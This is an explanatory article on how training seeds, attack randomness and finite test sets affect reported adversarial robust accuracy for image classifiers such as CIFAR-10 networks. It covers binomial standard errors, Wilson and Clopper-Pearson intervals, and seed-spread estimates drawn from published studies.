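# Random seeds and test-set sampling error in adversarial robust accuracy

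## What is robust accuracy, and what kinds of chance affect it?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. An attacker can change the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice and still make the network return a wrong label. Researchers call the change an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within a stated limit.

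Researchers who propose a new way to train robust networks usually support it by reporting higher robust accuracy. The reported gain is typically one or two percentage points, based on one trained network and a test set of 10,000 images or fewer. Judging whether such a gain is meaningful requires knowing how much robust accuracy varies by chance.

### Attacks, and training against them

Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as deer and trucks. The test set contains 10,000 of them. The usual limit on the attacker's changes, or budget, is 8/255, which means the attacker may raise or lower each of a picture's 3,072 colour values by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind a widely used public leaderboard, explains that researchers choose budgets of this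 kind so that no allowed change alters a picture's true label.

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the defence that most later methods build on: attack the training images, then train on the results. In the notation of Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, the aim is

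$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\; \ell\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and S for the set of perturbations within the budget. The loss ℓ grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker looks for the perturbation of each image that gives the highest loss. In the outer part, the trainer looks for weights that keep the average of these highest losses low.

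Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximates it. PGD starts at a random point inside the budget and repeats one step:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{proj}_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta^{(k)};\theta),y\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. PGD moves every value by a small amount α in the direction that increases the loss, and the projection moves any value outside the permitted range back into it. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of 2/255 for each image during training. Training on images perturbed in this way is called PGD adversarial training.

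### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

For n test images, the exact robust accuracy of a network f is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The words "for every" are the trouble. Checking all permitted perturbations is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which in practice rules it out for large ones. So researchers run an attack and count the images on which it fails. If the attack succeeds on an image, that settles the matter, because anyone can check the adversarial example. If it fails, the image may be safe, or the attack may have missed something. The measured figure can therefore lie above the exact one but never below it. In the literature "robust accuracy" nearly always means this measured figure, under the strongest attack tried.

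A weak attack overstates a network's robust accuracy, so the field needed a common attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence. The first is a form of PGD that sets its own step size, halving it when progress stalls. The second is the same search with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random square patches, up to 5,000 times per image. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. On the CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues, robust accuracy was between 44.28% and 53.10% under the single attacks and 44.04%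 under all four together. The original evaluation had reported 47.04%.

### Where chance gets in

Suppose one group reports 51.3% for its method, and a second group repeats the whole exercise and gets 50.9%. Several things may have differed.

One source of chance is the training seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. It fixes the network's initial weights, the order of the training images, their random crops and flips (augmentation), and the random starts of PGD. Even with the same seed, graphics processors may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding, and these small differences can grow over thousands of training steps. A run is one complete training with fixed settings and one seed. The seed spread is the standard deviation of robust accuracy, measured on one fixed test set, over runs that differ only in the seed. For PGD adversarial training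 on CIFAR-10, it is commonly a few tenths of a percentage point.

Robust accuracy also depends on which images happen to be in the test set. The 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set are a sample from a much larger population, and the same network would get a somewhat different score on another 10,000. This variation is called sampling error. It grows as the test set shrinks, and researchers use smaller test sets when attacks take a lot of computation. For example, RobustBench evaluates ImageNet networks on 5,000 images, and Croce and Hein used 1,000.

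Randomness in the attack also affects robust accuracy. PGD starts at a random point and Square Attack draws random patches, so a second run of either attack on the same network and images may succeed on a slightly different subset of the images.

Finally, researchers choose which network to report. Robustness rises and falls during training, so they save copies (checkpoints) along the way and keep the best. Gowal and colleagues also trained two networks for each setting and kept the one that did better on 1,024 images outside the test set. Choosing favours lucky results, though it adds no randomness of its own.

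### How much attack randomness matters

Attack randomness is the easiest of these to measure because measuring it requires no new training. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks. The last column of the table below gives their standard deviations (roughly, the typical distance of one result from the average) as numbers of test images.

| Data and budget | Mean robust accuracy | Standard deviation, points | In images |
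|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 62.82% | 0.016 | 1.6 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10, total length of the perturbation 0.5 | 78.80% | 0.000 | 0 of 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 28.84% | 0.018 | 1.8 of 10,000 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 25.31% | 0.010 | 0.5 of 5,000 |

Other papers also found little variation between repeated evaluations of the same network. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Attack*, ran an attack with a learned update rule four times on each of four CIFAR-10 networks and got standard deviations of 0.01 points. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, evaluated nine networks three times each and got a spread of 0.00 to 0.02 for AutoAttack and 0.00 to 0.04 for plain PGD.

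Robust accuracy varies little between runs of an attack, even though each run starts from a different random point, because different starts lead to different perturbations that do about equal damage. Madry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Most images are therefore either broken every time or never, and only borderline images can change between runs. If an image survives with probability p, independently of the other images, it adds p(1−p) to the variance of the number of surviving images. A standard deviation of 1.6 images is then about what ten images would produce if each had a 50% chance of surviving and the other 9,990 had the same result in every run.

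The exceptions involve other kinds of attack or network. In *Square Attack* (2019), Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues ran that attack alone with ten seeds on 1,000 handwritten digits. Robust accuracy was 87.0% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points when the limit applied to the change in each pixel, and 16.0% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points when it applied to the total length of the change. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), three attack seeds gave standard deviations of up to 1.2 points for a single target network and 0.3 for the average over eleven. Results also vary for networks that add random noise to their own computation. Croce and Hein found standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.85 points over five evaluations of such networks, which RobustBench does not admit.

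For AutoAttack on an ordinary adversarially trained network, attack randomness changes robust accuracy by only hundredths of a point, which is small enough to ignore when assessing a one-point gain. Changing software library versions can have a larger effect. Croce and colleagues saw the same ImageNet network's accuracy on unattacked images shift by up to 0.16 points between versions.

### Weak attacks err in one direction

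An attack can be weak even if robust accuracy varies little when the attack is repeated with different random seeds. A weak attack can miss the same adversarial examples in every run, so the results are consistent but overestimate robust accuracy.

Wu and colleagues report three PGD evaluations of a network trained with MART, a variant of adversarial training. The robust accuracies averaged 63.49% and differed by a few hundredths of a point, but AutoAttack gave 56.74%. Repeating PGD more times would not have revealed this gap of almost seven points. Comparing two methods does not cancel the error either. A network trained with extra unlabelled images scored 63.17% under PGD, just behind the MART network, but 60.13% under AutoAttack, more than three points ahead of it. Gowal and colleagues attribute MART's inflated PGD accuracy to gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points the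 attacker towards damaging perturbations. One of their large MART networks scored 71.08% under a 20-step PGD attack and 60.63% under stronger attacks.

Restarting a weak attack and counting an input as broken if any run succeeds lowers robust accuracy, sometimes very slowly. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked a digit classifier with PGD and measured a robust accuracy of 79.6% with 1 random restart, 67.4% with 10 and 59.8% with 100. A single run of Square Attack lowered it to 16.7%.

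This bias has distorted published figures far more than attack randomness has. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 networks from recent papers and got a lower robust accuracy than the original for all but one, with a drop of more than ten points for 13 of them. AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. One network with a published figure of 52.4% dropped to 18.50% under AutoAttack and to 7.40% once Croce and colleagues gave Square Attack 30 restarts. They therefore added a warning that appears whenever Square Attack lowers the figure by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks. The known overestimate is much smaller on ordinary adversarially trained networks. The learned attack of Yang and colleagues gave a lower figure than AutoAttack on all 12 networks they tried, by 0.15 points or less on 11 of them and by 0.40 on the other. Nobody knows how much lower the exact values are.

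### One network or a training method?

People often use the same percentage to report how robust a network is and how good its training method is, but the two uses need different error bars.

Someone who downloads a trained network needs to know how robust that particular network is, so it doesn't matter what another seed would have produced. The relevant uncertainty is sampling error, plus a little attack randomness. Someone who wants to train their own network will use a new seed, and probably other data, so they need to know the method's average robust accuracy and how much the results vary. For this purpose, one trained network is a single sample. Testing it on a million images would measure that network's robust accuracy precisely but leave the method's average unknown.

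Leaderboards such as RobustBench evaluate individual trained networks, but readers take the ranking as a ranking of methods. The risk in doing so depends on how much results vary across seeds. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds, with the best and worst networks 83% apart. It measures certified robustness, which is established by a proof rather than by the failure of an attack. With that much variation, a figure from one network is nearly useless as a description of the method. Robust accuracy under attack varies far less across seeds, but one network's result is still distinct from the method's typical result.

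### What a "±" may mean

*Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports robust accuracies under PGD of 22.42, 22.23, 22.27, 22.12 and 22.52% over five runs, with a mean of 22.31%.

The standard deviation measures how far single runs scatter around their mean. To calculate it, one squares each run's distance from the mean, adds the squares, divides by the number of runs minus one and takes the square root. Here that gives 0.16 points (the paper prints 0.15). More runs would give a better estimate of this scatter but would not make it smaller.

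The standard error describes how far the mean of these five runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 0.07 points. With 20 runs and the same standard deviation, it would be half as large.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, if the whole experiment were repeated many times, about 95% of such ranges would contain the true mean. With only five runs, the range must extend 2.78 standard errors, or 0.20 points, to either side of the measured mean.

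An author could correctly report the same five runs as 22.31 ± 0.16, ± 0.07 or ± 0.20, depending on whether the ± is a standard deviation, a standard error or half the width of a 95% interval. Papers often don't say which they used. Gowal and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 baseline ten times and report 50.80±0.23%, but don't say what the ± means where they introduce the figure. It is most likely a standard deviation. If 0.23 were instead half the width of a 95% interval, the standard deviation between runs would be 0.32 points, and if it were a standard error, 0.73. A single new run at 51.5% would be rare if the standard deviation were 0.23 points but quite ordinary if it were 0.73.

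Papers can also mislabel the spread they report. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) gives figures from ±0.2 to ±0.7 over three runs, and calls them "variances" in a table caption but standard deviations in the text. The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so a variance of 0.2 would mean a standard deviation of 0.45 points. Wu and colleagues also head their table of repeated evaluations "variance" but give the values in percent. If an entry of 0.01 were a variance, the standard deviation would be 0.1 points, ten times as large. The RobustBench repeats make it more likely that these values are mislabeled standard deviations.

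Even when a ± figure is correctly labeled, the label does not show what varied. *Auto-ART* (2026), a paper on automated robustness testing, reports a correlation of 0.82 ± 0.03 and a 95% interval from 0.71 to 0.93, which is almost four times as wide. A few lines later, it uses "± 1.8" for the standard deviation across ten different networks. Its error estimates are based on "5 independent random seeds", which determine the choice of data and the starting points of the attacks but do not involve retraining any network.

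## How much can a finite test set move a robust accuracy figure?

Using different test images would change a robust accuracy figure much more than rerunning AutoAttack, which changes it by hundredths of a percentage point. A short formula gives the size of the test-set effect.

### The binomial standard error

Take one trained network and one attack, and keep both fixed. Let p be the share of all images in the population that the network still classifies correctly under that attack. A researcher draws n images independently, attacks each one, and writes down 1 if the network gets it right and 0 if not. Each entry is 1 with probability p, so its average value is p and its variance is

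$$p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

The variances of independent entries add up, so the number of correct images has variance np(1−p). Robust accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root is the standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Nobody knows p, so the formula uses the measured robust accuracy instead. The CIFAR-10 network that Croce and colleagues attacked with four seeds had a robust accuracy of 62.82%, which gives a standard error of 0.48 points, or 48 images in 10,000. Attack randomness on that network came to 1.6 images, a thirtieth as much. With this many images, the scores from different test sets closely follow a normal distribution, so 95% of them lie within 1.96 standard errors of p.

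The formula does not correct for a weak attack, which makes p itself too high.

### Why 50% is the worst case

The product p(1−p) is largest at p = 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. On the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, a clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) of 94% has a standard error of 0.24 points, while a robust accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 0.50 points. Measuring this robust accuracy as precisely as the clean accuracy would take about 44,000 images.

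A gain of one point is therefore about four standard errors for a clean accuracy of 94%, but only two for a robust accuracy of 50%. Better defences have not reduced the standard error much, because it changes slowly when accuracy is near 50%. The top entry on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 in April 2026 had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, with a standard error of 0.44 points.

### Test-set sizes in practice

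Researchers usually attack the whole test set for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) follows the RobustBench convention, which uses all 10,000 test images for each of these datasets and a fixed 5,000 for ImageNet. The ImageNet validation set, which serves as the test set, has 50,000 images. Croce and colleagues considered it infeasible to run computationally intensive attacks on all of them, so they drew 5,000 at random, once, and published the image identifiers. AutoAttack took 1.6 hours on one GPU to evaluate a small ImageNet network on 5,000 images, so the full set would take about 16 hours. It took 11.8 hours for a larger network on CIFAR-10.

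Some recent papers use far fewer images. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), a study of how networks leak their training data, runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images per network. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), which tests whether language models can break published defences, supplies 1,000 images for each defence. *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (2026) attacks networks trained on very small synthetic data sets and tests them on ten-class subsets of ImageNet. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, which would make 500, and the paper's accuracies for an earlier method do move in steps of 0.2 points, or one image in 500. (The paper describes them as averages over five runs, which would normally give finer steps.)

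At the small end of test-set sizes, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) takes the first 100 test images that a network classifies correctly and tries to prove, within 20 minutes, that the network withstands changes such as shearing the image. The result is a share of the correctly classified images, so it must be multiplied by clean accuracy to be comparable with an ordinary robust accuracy.

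| Test images | 95% interval at p = 50% | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±1.0 points | Full CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 test set |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | RobustBench's fixed ImageNet subset |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | *AutoAdvExBench*; Croce and Hein on ImageNet |
| 500 | ±4.4 points | *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* (size inferred) |
| 100 | ±9.8 points | *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (proofs, not attacks) |

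An interval of ±3 points hardly matters when testing whether an attack works, because the defences in *AutoAdvExBench* average 85.8% accuracy without an attack and a working attack can remove most of that. It matters a great deal when someone claims a one-point gain from a new training method. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many images. An interval of ±0.5 points at p = 50% would need 38,416 images, nearly four CIFAR-10 test sets.

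*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) gives a small example of sampling error. It evaluates networks on CINIC-10, which includes ImageNet images shrunk to CIFAR size, once with the ImageNet part of the test set and once with a subsample of 10,000 images. The clean accuracies differ slightly, which the paper attributes to the subsampling.

### When the simple formula fails

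The simple interval, measured accuracy ± 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable when n is small or p is close to 0% or 100%. In *Mind Your Margin and Boundary*, one network's robust accuracy on a set of ten dog breeds is 0.00% under PGD. The simple formula gives 0 ± 0, which wrongly implies that there is no sampling error. If the test set had 500 images, a true robust accuracy of up to about 0.8% would be consistent with the result.

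The simple formula goes wrong because it puts the measured share p̂ into the standard error, where the true p belongs. The Wilson interval instead contains every value of p for which

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows, squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

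$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the proof succeeded for 4 of 100 images under the middle of three shear settings. The simple 95% interval is 4.0 ± 3.8 points, or 0.2% to 7.8%. For the Wilson interval, z² is 3.84, so the midpoint is (0.04 + 0.0192)/1.0384 = 5.7% and the half-width is 1.96 × √(0.000384 + 0.000096)/1.0384 = 4.1 points. This interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, extending further above the measured 4% than below it. Both intervals strictly require a random sample, but these were the first 100 images.

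The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. It excludes a value of p only if that value would produce a count at least as extreme as the observed one, in the same direction, less than 2.5% of the time. For 4 of 100, the interval runs from 1.1% to 9.9%.

In simulations, the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both did better than the simple interval. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) counted how often each kind of 95% interval contained the true value. The simple interval consistently did so less than 95% of the time, especially for small samples and high p. Wilson's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and its lowest was 89%, for a sample of 11 with p = 95%. Clopper-Pearson's coverage was almost always above 95%, but its intervals were modestly wider. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust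 the Results* (2026) scored intervals on width and misses combined, and recommends Wilson for yes-or-no data.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* advises against CLT-based intervals for fewer than a few hundred data points. For a robust accuracy near 50% on 10,000 images, the simple and Wilson intervals agree to within a thousandth of a percentage point. Wilson is the better default for subsets of a few hundred images and for any figure close to 0% or 100%. Clopper-Pearson suits cases where an interval that is too narrow would do more harm than one that is slightly too wide.

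Retraining with another seed would produce another network with its own p, which none of these formulas accounts for. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), on recognising autism from brain scans, gives a Wilson interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for 57 correct answers out of 60 (the simple formula would have put the upper end above 100%), and notes that the interval does not cover repeated training.

### Robust accuracy for a single class

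CIFAR-10 has 1,000 test images per class, so a class with 50% robust accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of ±3.1 points. The interval is wider for CIFAR-100, which has 100 test images per class. A class with 28.84% robust accuracy, the overall figure for the CIFAR-100 network in RobustBench's repeated evaluations, would have an interval of about ±9 points.

Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy differs widely between CIFAR-10 classes and is especially low for deer when the attack budget limits the change to each colour value. A large deficit is well outside the ±3 points of sampling error. But finding the same weakness in many networks is weaker confirmation than it looks, because every network was tested on the same 1,000 deer images.

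They also summarise the disparity as the standard deviation across classes divided by the average. Sampling error inflates this ratio. Suppose all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 had the same true robust accuracy of 28.84%. The measured class figures would still have a standard deviation of 4.5 points, which is 16% of the average, and the lowest would typically be near 18%. A worst-class figure reported on CIFAR-100 is therefore low partly by chance. With ten equally robust classes of 1,000 images each at 57%, the standard deviation would be only 1.6 points.

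Differences in robust accuracy between classes slightly reduce the standard error of the overall figure, because the CIFAR-10 test set contains exactly 1,000 images of each class and so its class mix does not vary by chance. If true robust accuracy varied between classes with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error at 50% overall would be 0.48 points instead of 0.50.

### Which images the interval covers

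The interval applies to new images drawn from the same source and selected and labelled in the same way. It also assumes that nobody chose the network by its score on these test images, which is doubtful when a whole field has used one test set for years.

The interval for RobustBench's ImageNet subset depends on which population the result is meant to describe. At 50% robust accuracy, it is ±1.4 points for new images of the ImageNet kind. For the full set of 50,000 validation images, it shrinks by a factor of √0.9 to ±1.3 points, because the subset already contains a tenth of them.

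It is hard to draw a new test set in the same way as the original. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) collected new images and matched them to the original test set as closely as they could. The new set, CIFAR-10.1, has about 2,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10 also came from. Clean accuracy fell by 4% to 10% on the new set, whereas sampling error on 2,000 images is about ±1.0 point for a network with 94% clean accuracy. A follow-up, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), reported drops of 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet.

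Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 raises the same problem. For a network at 50%, the set's 2,000 images give an interval of ±2.2 points, but only for images like those in CIFAR-10.1. The ±1.0-point interval from the original test set does not apply to them. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked hundreds of networks on CIFAR-10.1, three other replacement test sets and 15 kinds of image corruption. Across these shifts, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points for networks trained on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget. The best network in the comparison fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, although its interval on the original test set was only ±0.9 points.

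Such shifts change the ranking of networks less than they change robust accuracy itself. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1 and found that robust accuracy there correlated highly with robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues found that a linear fit to the original robust accuracy predicts robust accuracy well on most shifted sets. However, the gaps between networks shrink. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the best network led the weakest by 27 points on CIFAR-10 and by 19 on average across the shifted sets.

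### The difference between two networks

Most papers compare two figures. If each network had its own independent test set of n images, the variances would add:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For accuracies near 50% and n = 10,000, the standard error of the difference is 0.71 points, so the 95% interval is ±1.4 points. The interval widens to ±2.0 points for 5,000 images and ±4.4 for 1,000. The ninth and tenth entries on the RobustBench leaderboard have robust accuracies of 67.73% and 67.31%. By the same formula, the gap between them is 0.42 ± 1.30 points, too uncertain to tell which network is better.

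Checking whether two single-network intervals overlap is the wrong test because it is too strict. For example, figures of 51.6% and 50.0% have overlapping intervals of ±1.0 points, but their difference of 1.6 points exceeds the 1.4-point threshold for a difference.

Even a margin of ±1.4 is too wide when both networks are tested on the same images, as they are on RobustBench and in nearly every paper. A test set with more than its share of hard images lowers both scores, so most of that error cancels in the difference. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the images that one network classifies correctly and the other does not.

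## How much does robust accuracy change when only the training seed changes?

For PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the spread in robust accuracy across training seeds is about a quarter of a percentage point, roughly half the test-set sampling error. Few researchers have measured this spread with more than five runs.

### Ten runs of one recipe

The best measurement comes from Gowal and colleagues, who trained a WRN-28-10, a wide residual network with 28 layers and 36 million weights, ten times in each of two settings. Each run took 200 passes through the training images (epochs), or about an hour and a half on 32 TPU cores. They then attacked all 10,000 test images with two versions of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD and a third attack aimed at chosen wrong classes. On another group's network, this combination gave a robust accuracy of 53.38% and AutoAttack gave 53.42%, so the results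 are comparable with AutoAttack figures.

With only the CIFAR-10 training images, the ten runs had a robust accuracy of 50.80 ± 0.23%, where the ± is most likely a standard deviation. In the second setting, Gowal and colleagues added 500,000 photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images, labelled by an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy rose by 7.6 points to 58.41 ± 0.25%, but the spread across seeds barely changed.

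Clean accuracy was less stable than robust accuracy. Without the extra data, it was 84.85 ± 1.20%, a spread five times that of robust accuracy. With the extra data, it was 90.93 ± 0.25%. The difference between these two spreads is too large to be chance with ten runs. Clean accuracy may have varied more than robust accuracy because each run kept the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on separate validation images, regardless of clean accuracy.

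One new run of the first recipe should score within 0.55 points of 50.80%, with 95% probability. (The margin is 2.26 × 0.23 × √1.1. The factor 2.26 replaces 1.96 because ten runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and √1.1 allows for the error in the ten-run mean.) Gowal and colleagues also report 51.91% for TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean against robust accuracy. This is above the range, so an ordinary PGD run would rarely do as well. With the extra data, the range is 57.8% to 59.0%. TRADES is again above it, at 59.45%, but MART is inside it, at 58.25%, so MART's result is no evidence of a difference from PGD training.

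### Other repeated runs

Most other measurements come from appendices in which researchers check that a new method does not depend on a lucky seed. Patil, Tuttle and colleagues (2021) proposed SNAP in *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models*. SNAP adds random noise to each image before it enters the network and adjusts the noise during training. They combined it with PGD adversarial training and with "free" adversarial training, which reduces computation by reusing gradients, and trained each combination four times. They attacked the networks under three kinds of perturbation budget and also counted the images that were still classified correctly under all three.

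*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results over three seeds for single-step training. The simplest single-step method uses the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces PGD's many small steps with one step as large as the whole budget. N-FGSM adds random noise to the image before that step.

| Source | Method, network and data | Attack | Runs | Mean | Standard deviation, points |
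|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues | PGD training, WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | Three strong attacks, 8/255 | 10 | 50.80% | 0.23 |
| Gowal and colleagues | The same with 500,000 extra images | Three strong attacks, 8/255 | 10 | 58.41% | 0.25 |
| Patil and colleagues | PGD training with SNAP, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, about 8/255, 1,000 images | 4 | 43.1% | 0.61 |
| Patil and colleagues | PGD training with SNAP, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, all three budgets, 1,000 images | 4 | 33.7% | 0.29 |
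| Patil and colleagues | Free training with SNAP, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, about 8/255, 1,000 images | 4 | 39.2% | 0.74 |
| Patil and colleagues | Free training with SNAP, ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD, all three budgets, 1,000 images | 4 | 30.4% | 0.83 |
| *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* | Self-distillation, ResNet-18, unbalanced CIFAR-100 | 20-step PGD | 5 | 22.31% | 0.16 |
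| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | FGSM training, WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | 3 | 61.58% | 0.12 |
| *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* | N-FGSM training, WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | 3 | 73.14% | 0.68 |
| *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* | Four methods against attacks on a few pixels | Sparse version of AutoAttack | 3 each | 61.2% to 65.5% | 0.2 to 0.7 |

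The SNAP rows have some of the largest spreads, perhaps mainly because Patil and colleagues attacked only the first 1,000 of the 10,000 test images. If runs differed independently from image to image, using a tenth of the images would multiply the seed spread by √10, or about 3.2. Gowal and colleagues' 0.23 points would become 0.73, close to the 0.61 and 0.74 that Patil and colleagues found under a similar budget. A seed spread is therefore hard to interpret without the number of test images. SNAP's own noise also adds to the spread. When Patil and colleagues tested one SNAP network ten times, its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.10 points.

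SNAP raised the share of images that survive all three budgets from about 15% to about 30% or more, a gain many times larger than any of these spreads, so they don't threaten the paper's conclusion. But a single result can still differ from the average. In the main comparison, free training with SNAP scored 29.6%, which is 0.8 percentage points below the mean of the four repeats, 30.4%.

In the long-tailed study, whose classes have very unequal numbers of training images, the seed matters more for some claims than for others. The new method's reported 22.42% under PGD came from the first of the five runs and was 0.11 points above their mean. The best competing method scored 21.85%, almost three standard deviations below that mean. Under AutoAttack the new method led by only 0.15 points, 18.73% against 18.58%, and the five-run check did not include AutoAttack. A different seed could plausibly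 reverse that order. A different seed is much less likely to reverse the gain on the ten rarest classes, where the five runs ranged from 17.7% to 18.0% under PGD and the best competitor scored 12.4%.

### How well do these runs pin down the spread?

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself a rough estimate. Suppose the results of k runs follow a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, and the measured standard deviation is s. Then (k−1)s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with k−1 degrees of freedom, and the 95% interval for σ is

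$$s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;s\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

The two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of that distribution, which are 19.02 and 2.70 for ten runs. For s = 0.23, the lower limit is 0.23 × √(9/19.02) = 0.16 points and the upper limit is 0.23 × √(9/2.70) = 0.42 points.

| Runs | Lower limit as a multiple of s | Upper limit as a multiple of s | Interval if s = 0.23 points |
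|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.28 | 0.12 to 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 3.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.87 | 0.14 to 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.83 | 0.16 to 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 0.17 to 0.34 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 1.25 | 0.19 to 0.29 |

Papers that repeat training usually do three runs. That is enough to rule out a tiny spread, but hardly enough to establish that the spread is small, because its upper confidence limit is more than six times the estimate.

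The standard deviation measured from three runs also tends to be too low, falling below the true value 63% of the time. Some software divides by the number of runs instead of by that number minus one, which lowers a three-run standard deviation by another 18%.

Much of the variation between rows in the table of seed spreads may therefore be noise. The SNAP spreads of 0.29 and 0.83 points differ by a factor of about three, but with four runs each, they would have to differ by a factor of almost four to be significantly different in a standard test at the 5% level. With three runs each, as in the sparse-attack experiments, the required factor is more than six.

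*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports a larger set of ± figures, eight in all, for four single-step methods at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. They range from 0.12 to 0.68 points. If they are standard deviations, all eight are consistent with a single true standard deviation of 0.43 points, so there is no good reason to call the method with 0.12 more stable than the one with 0.68.

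If Gowal and colleagues' two settings have the same true standard deviation, pooling the twenty runs gives an estimate of 0.24 points, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.36. This estimate is probably the best available for PGD adversarial training of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

### ImageNet, transformers and generated data

Repeated-run measurements are hard to find for the larger networks and much larger datasets that current work often uses. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, for example, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) train a vision transformer and wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 together with 1, 20 or 50 million images generated by a diffusion model. On ImageNet, they add 4 million generated images and start from networks that another group has already trained on other data.

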